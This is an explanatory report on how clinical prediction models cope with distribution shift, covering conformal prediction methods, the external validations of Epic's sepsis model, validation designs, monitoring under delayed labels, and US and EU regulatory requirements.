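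A range of probabilities may not settle a decision. Suppose doctors should treat a patient when the probability of illness is above 20%. A range from 5% to 15% means no treatment, and a range from 25% to 60% means treatment, but a range from 7% to 37% leaves the question open. The hospital can then apply a worst-case decision rule or ask a doctor for a diagnosis. If it widens the ranges to allow for very large changes in the data, almost every range will include 20%, and the model will hardly ever help.

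More information can make a credal set vaguer. Someone tosses a fair coin, then a second coin whose bias is completely unknown. The probability that the first coin shows heads is 50%. If we then learn that the two coins match, that probability becomes equal to the second coin's unknown probability of heads, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Some critics see it as a reason to prefer a single probability, while defenders of credal sets reply that the new information does tie a known quantity to an unknown one.

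A credal set can also be narrow and wrong. If every model in it learned the same shortcut from the same source data, the true probability after a reversal may lie outside the set.

Sloman and colleagues bound a learner's epistemic error, which they define as the total variation distance between its predicted distribution and the target. Their bound adds the effects of a restricted class of models, too few data and a shift between source and target. In the simplest case, a learner knows the average distribution over many hospitals exactly, and the new hospital comes from the same population of hospitals. The chance that its error is at least $\alpha$ is then at most $V/\alpha^2$, where $V$ measures how much hospitals vary. If the probability of any event has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 between hospitals, the chance of an error of 0.3 or more is at most 11%. With an unknown shift, the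 new hospital may come from a different population, and the bound includes an extra term whose size is unknown. The result also does not show whether credal sets give better warnings than ensembles.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. Haußmann and colleagues contrast it with deep ensembles, whose uncertainty estimates developers have to validate by experiment. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any model:

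1. Train the model on part of the data and set aside 999 other cases for calibration.
2. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores. For a 90% target, take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 70% for influenza, 20% for a cold and 10% for pneumonia, the set contains influenza and a cold. A set with many diagnoses signals that the patient needs a doctor.

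The proof starts with 1,000 scores: the 999 from the calibration cases and the new patient's true score. If the order of the cases carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. For $n$ calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the rule takes the score with rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.

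Exchangeability means that the order of the data carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated or useless, though the prediction sets will then be large.

The 90% coverage is an average over all patients. If one patient in ten is 65 or older, coverage could be 95% for younger patients and 45% for older ones, since 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. At a hospital where half the patients are 65 or older, coverage would fall to 70%, even though it is unchanged within each age group.

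A shift breaks exchangeability, but the size of the shift limits how far coverage can fall. If the new patient is independent of the calibration data and the total variation distance between source and target is at most 0.2, the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer can fall by at most 20 points, so a 90% target guarantees only 70%. For the hospital with older patients, the distance is 0.4 and the guarantee is only 50%, though actual coverage is 70%. If the shift is unknown, so is the distance, and we cannot calculate this guarantee.

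### Weighting the calibration cases

Statisticians have found ways to restore the guarantee, each at a price. If the shift is a pure covariate shift, the developer can weight the calibration scores by the density ratio $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, as Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019. For a new patient with input $x$, the threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t} w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)}\ \ge\ 0.9$$

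where $s_i$ is the score of calibration case $i$. With equal weights and 999 cases, this gives the 900th smallest score again.

For the hospital with older patients, the earlier weights of 5 and 5/9 bring coverage back to at least 90%. But because the weights are uneven, 1,000 calibration cases give about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula. If the new patient's own weight is more than a tenth of the total, no threshold is high enough to guarantee 90% coverage, so the set contains every diagnosis.

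The developer also has to know the density ratio, which requires inputs from the target population or a reliable description of the future patients. If the estimated weights correspond to a distribution at a total variation distance of 0.05 from the real target, the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 85%.

### Adjusting as answers arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. It changes the allowed miss rate $\alpha_t$ after every case:

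$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(0.1-\mathrm{miss}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the allowed miss rate from 10% to 9.1%, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it from 10% to 10.1%. If the allowed rate falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer.

However the data change, the average miss rate over $T$ cases then differs from 10% by at most $0.91/(0.01\,T)$. This limit is about 9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000.

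The guarantee covers only this long-run average. A method could satisfy it with useless predictions, by listing every diagnosis for nine patients and none for the tenth. The rule also needs the true diagnosis soon after each prediction. Starting from a rate of 10%, the rule with $\gamma=0.01$ allows at most 12 misses in a row before it lists every diagnosis. But if a diagnosis takes two weeks to confirm and the hospital sees 50 patients a day, about 700 patients pass through before the first correction, and in a new epidemic these may be the patients for whom a warning matters most.

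### Planning for a limited shift

A robust version makes the sets larger in advance, using an assumed limit on the shift. If the total variation distance is at most 0.05, the developer can aim for 95% coverage in the source to guarantee 90% in the target. A limit on reweighting works in a similar way. If no case can become more than five times as common, a source miss rate of 2% becomes at most 10%. With 999 calibration scores and a 90% target, the thresholds are:

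| Assumed limit on the shift | Threshold |
|---|---|
| No shift | 900th smallest score |
| Total variation distance of 0.05 | 950th |
| Total variation distance of 0.1 or more | None: the set contains every answer |
| No case more than 5 times as common | 980th |
| No case more than 20 times as common | 995th |

A total variation distance of 0.1 is enough to void the guarantee, because the shift could be made up entirely of cases that the prediction set misses. Reweighting can't handle cases that don't occur in the source data, even though its limits seem less strict.

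In 2025 Liviu Aolaritei and colleagues combined two kinds of change by allowing every score to move a little and a small share of scores to move by any amount. If scores can rise by up to 0.03 and 5% of them can change by any amount, the threshold is the 950th smallest score plus 0.03. This method suits a hospital that expects a slightly different scanner and a few unusual patients. As with any ambiguity set, the hospital has to choose both limits itself.

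Sloman and colleagues leave extending their bound to conformal predictors for future work. No version of conformal prediction can include a diagnosis that is not on the model's list. If 30% of patients in an epidemic have a disease that had no name when the hospital bought the model, coverage cannot exceed 70%, even if every prediction set contains every diagnosis on the list.

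## What evidence can justify using a model when the coming shift is unknown?

Hospitals already rely on models even though nobody can put a limit on their error after a shift. One of the best-documented examples warns staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It repeatedly calculates a sepsis score for every patient, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

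### The Epic sepsis model

Epic developed its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had supplied none of the training data (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

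At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Of those, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

This drop was not due only to a distribution shift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the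 one that matters to patients.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The low threshold affects the number of false alarms, but it can't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The objection about tuning is more persuasive, since retraining on local data can improve a model's ranking of patients.

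Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found another problem in 77,582 stays at the same hospitals. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also removed scores from after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could get a good score by repeating what doctors already suspected. (Early scores also have less data behind them, which may explain part of the drop.)

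### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaced the original logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained it:

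| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUCs were similar to the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. But a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold. Catching 60% of the cases at Michigan required a threshold of 14, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer.

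The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for them, so the researchers left them out. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan instead of 60%.

Results also depend on how researchers define sepsis and count alerts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to staff. Among the same 198,494 encounters, the model had an AUC of 0.94 under one standard definition, which identified 2,366 cases of sepsis, and 0.85 under another, which identified 3,881.

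Tuttle, Maas and colleagues' 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly evaluation also found about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over 12 hours, so the 0.62 may partly reflect the method or the lack of local training.

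Epic sells a separate model for children. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test on 166,943 emergency visits in New York, in which the model identified 36% of 189 sepsis cases. When it gave no alert, the child was free of sepsis at least 99% of the time, but a model that never gave an alert would be right about 99.9% of the time, because sepsis occurred in only about 0.1% of the visits.

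### Choosing a validation design

Each way of validating a model can reveal only the changes between its training data and its test data:

| Design | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | Errors on new cases from the same source | Differences between places or periods |
| Leaving out one site at a time | Differences between the sites in the dataset | Faults that all the sites share |
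| Training on the past, testing on later data | Changes that happened during the recorded period | Changes of a new kind |
| Outside validation | Differences at a new site, and poor definitions | Later changes at that site |
| Silent use on live patients | Missing data and faults in the live system | The effect of alerts on staff |

Outside validation exposed the problem with billing codes because a different team chose the definition used to label patients. Leaving out one of Epic's three original health systems could not have revealed the problem if all three labeled patients with billing codes.

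Validation across sites also needs many sites. Suppose a fifth hospital is as likely to have the lowest AUC as any of the four in the 2026 study. It then has a one in five chance of doing worse than all of them, even though the study included 227,091 encounters. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 hospitals. These odds would no longer hold if a shift made the new hospital unlike the others. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model's first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A developer should therefore look for sites that differ in these respects instead of adding similar ones.

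Testing on later data has the same limitation. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on records from early 2023, checked its performance every week from March to August 2024, and found no decline. This is good evidence about ordinary changes over about a year, but no new epidemic occurred in that period.

### Giving recent folds more weight

When the data change gradually, a developer may want to give recent test results more weight than old ones. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, analyses a procedure for choosing between candidate models:

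1. Train every candidate on a few consecutive periods, such as three months, and test it on the period that follows.
2. Move this window forward by one period and repeat until the end of the record.
3. Average each candidate's test errors, using weights $w_k$ fixed in advance for the folds.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest average and retrain it on the most recent periods.

The analysis assumes that the distribution moves continuously. For any two times $t$ and $t'$,

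$$\mathrm{TV}(P_t,P_{t'}) \le L\,|t-t'|^{\alpha}, \qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

where $L$ limits the speed of the change. If $\alpha=1$ and $L=0.02$ per month, distributions a month apart can differ by at most 0.02 and distributions a year apart by at most 0.24. Folds more than 50 months old may have nothing in common with the present.

Under this assumption, Baranovski bounds how much worse the chosen candidate can be than the best one available. The bound includes a weighted average of the drift between each fold and the time of use, which shrinks as recent folds get more weight. It also includes a noise term proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}$. This factor is 1/6 with 36 equally weighted folds and 1 if only the latest fold counts. Noise matters less when each period contains more cases, so recent folds should then get more weight.

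Baranovski tested this on two real datasets, comparing equal weights, the latest fold alone, and a rule that halves a fold's weight each time a period as long as the training window passes. In US earnings data, sex was the best single predictor of pay until 1982, and education from 1983. With 2,000 workers a year, using the latest fold alone detected the change first, while the halving rule took until 1988 and equal weights until 1990. With 100 workers or fewer, the latest fold was too noisy and did three to four times worse than the halving rule.

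The flight-delay data gave the opposite result. Departure time was usually the best predictor, and other predictors overtook it only briefly. With at least 250 flights a month, equal weights did best, because relying on the latest fold meant responding to changes that were already over. The halving rule was never the worst of the three on either dataset, so it is a reasonable default when nobody knows how the data will change.

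The theorem is much less useful as a guarantee. Nobody knows $L$ or $\alpha$ for the future, and in these tests the noise terms of the bound alone were about 200 times the excess error that Baranovski observed. The bound also compares the chosen candidate only with the other candidates, all of which may fail. Continuity is a strong assumption for a hospital. If a new records system changes every patient's entries overnight, the distance can jump from 0 to 1, and no weighting of the old folds will prepare the model for it.

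### Four kinds of protection for a sepsis model

A hospital can reduce the damage from a harmful shift even if validation can't rule one out. Varshney and Alemzadeh take four strategies from safety engineering, and a hospital could apply each of them to a sepsis model.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when an airship uses helium instead of hydrogen. Developers of a sepsis model can leave out antibiotic orders and other signs that a doctor already suspects the disease. Varshney and Alemzadeh also recommend models that people can read. They do not accept explanations added to a complex model afterwards, because those explanations are not the rule that makes the predictions. This recommendation can conflict with accuracy, since the second version of Epic's sepsis model is more complex than the first but performed better at all four sites.

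A safety reserve leaves room for conditions to be worse than expected. A hospital unsure which threshold it needs could choose 14, the lowest in the 2026 study, and accept more false alarms. At Michigan, this threshold flagged about 17% of patients without sepsis. Varshney and Alemzadeh also suggest a reserve for fairness, which keeps the risk of harm to a protected group below 1.25 times the risk to others. Epic's model for children missed 78% of sepsis cases among Black children and 64% among all children, a ratio of about 1.2, and the ratio to other children would be somewhat higher. A model that misses most cases in every group can meet this limit and still be unsafe.

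Safe fail requires the hospital to have a way to care for patients when the model cannot give a reliable score. If a patient has no blood count yet, the display should show that no prediction is available, since staff could mistake a low score for good news. A nurse should then screen the patient. The reject option or a large prediction set can trigger the same response.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the model, such as training, audits and local tests. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* states that the company's models need analysis and tuning in each setting, and Epic offers hospitals a tool for checking the sepsis model on their own patients. Hospitals can also limit repeated alerts, but Tuttle and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours reduced the hour-by-hour AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. Muting after an early false alarm can suppress a later warning that the patient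 needs. A safeguard therefore needs testing together with the model.

### Monitoring and delayed labels

Monitoring starts before the model goes into use, when the hospital records what normal data look like. After release it can work as follows:

1. Every day, check how many entries are missing and whether units or codes have changed.
2. Compare the new patients' records, the model's scores and the number of alerts with their normal ranges.
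3. When diagnoses become available, calculate the error rate for all patients and for important groups.
4. If a result crosses a limit set in advance, follow an agreed plan, such as reviewing every case or turning the model off.

The first two checks need no labels and can work quickly. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 predictions a day and normally gets 180 alerts. If patients are independent, chance alone changes that number by about 12 from day to day, so 220 alerts would be a clear warning. But more alerts could mean either more sepsis or more errors, and neither check would detect a pure concept shift.

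Measuring the error rate requires labels, and errors can accumulate before they arrive. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 15% and labels take 30 days to arrive. At 1,000 predictions a day, the model makes 100 extra errors a day, or about 3,000 before the first labels arrive. One day's labels are then enough to detect the change, since 150 errors is far outside the normal range of roughly 50 ± 14. Almost all the extra errors before detection therefore come from the delay, and a more sensitive statistical test would hardly reduce them.

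A faster source of labels would help far more. If doctors reviewed 100 random cases from each day within two days, the hospital could set an alarm to go off at 12 or more errors in a day's sample. With a normal error rate of 5%, there would be a false alarm about once every eight months. After the rise to 15%, the first day's sample would have an 84% chance of setting off the alarm. The hospital would then usually avoid more than 2,500 of the 3,000 extra errors. This requires a diagnosis that doctors can confirm quickly, so it would not work for a cancer that may take years to appear.

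### When alerts change the labels

The model's alerts can also change the data used to judge it. Wong and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, making it more likely that the patient counts as a case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues consider this a limitation, although sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

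Successful treatment can make a model's correct alerts look false. Suppose the model flags 100 patients who would all develop sepsis without treatment, and doctors prevent it in 40 of them. In the records, 60 alerts will then appear correct and 40 false. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model may learn that patients like those 40 are at low risk and stop flagging them.

Running a model silently avoids this problem, because staff can't respond to scores they don't see. Hiding some alerts at random would also provide a fair comparison later, but withholding a warning that could save a patient may be unethical. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

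### What regulators require

Regulators in the US and the EU focus on how companies test, change and monitor AI systems. Neither the US guidance nor the EU AI Act sets a numerical limit on a model's error after an unknown shift.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A December 2022 law lets it authorise planned changes to a device in advance, so the maker need not apply again for each one. The FDA's December 2024 final guidance for AI devices recommends that the maker's plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. This makes it easier to retrain a model when the patient population changes, if the plan covers that kind of retraining.

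However, the patients can change while the device stays the same, so the plan alone may not reveal that retraining is necessary. Draft guidance from January 2025 also covers monitoring after release. The guidance recommendations do not cover every hospital model, because US law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device if doctors can review the basis for its advice themselves.

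The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them, and must suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a serious risk.

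These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Limited and reversible use

A hospital that cannot bound a model's error rate can still limit the number of errors. If it uses the model for $N$ decisions a day and stops after $D$ days, the model can make at most

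$$N \times D$$

wrong decisions, whatever happens to the data. A trial with 50 patients a day for 10 days can therefore lead to no more than 500 errors. The hospital can start with silent use, then show alerts on one ward, and expand only if the results are good. The limit holds only if the trial ends automatically unless somebody decides to renew it. If the hospital waits for an alarm instead, a failure that the alarm doesn't detect could continue indefinitely.

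A successful trial is limited evidence because a small trial will often miss a rare fault. Each expansion also raises the possible number of errors. A company can limit those errors by releasing an update to a few hospitals first. If each of the 731 hospitals made 1,000 predictions a day, the rise in error described earlier would cause about 2.2 million extra errors in 30 days, compared with 30,000 if only ten hospitals had the update.

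This approach works best when a mistake is easy to correct and people can still do the job without the model. A sepsis alert nearly meets these conditions if doctors and nurses continue their usual checks, because a patient the model misses still gets ordinary care. If the model has replaced those checks, a missed case may lead to a death, which turning the model off cannot reverse. False alarms also do some harm, since they take up staff time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

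A limited trial cannot replace a bound when even one error would be unacceptable, when the harm appears only years later, or when every copy of a model has to act at once. A trial in ordinary times also cannot show what will happen in an epidemic. A hospital could prepare by agreeing to return the model to silent use when patient records look unusual, until doctors have checked its predictions on the new cases. It would also have to keep enough trained staff to manage without the alerts during its busiest weeks.
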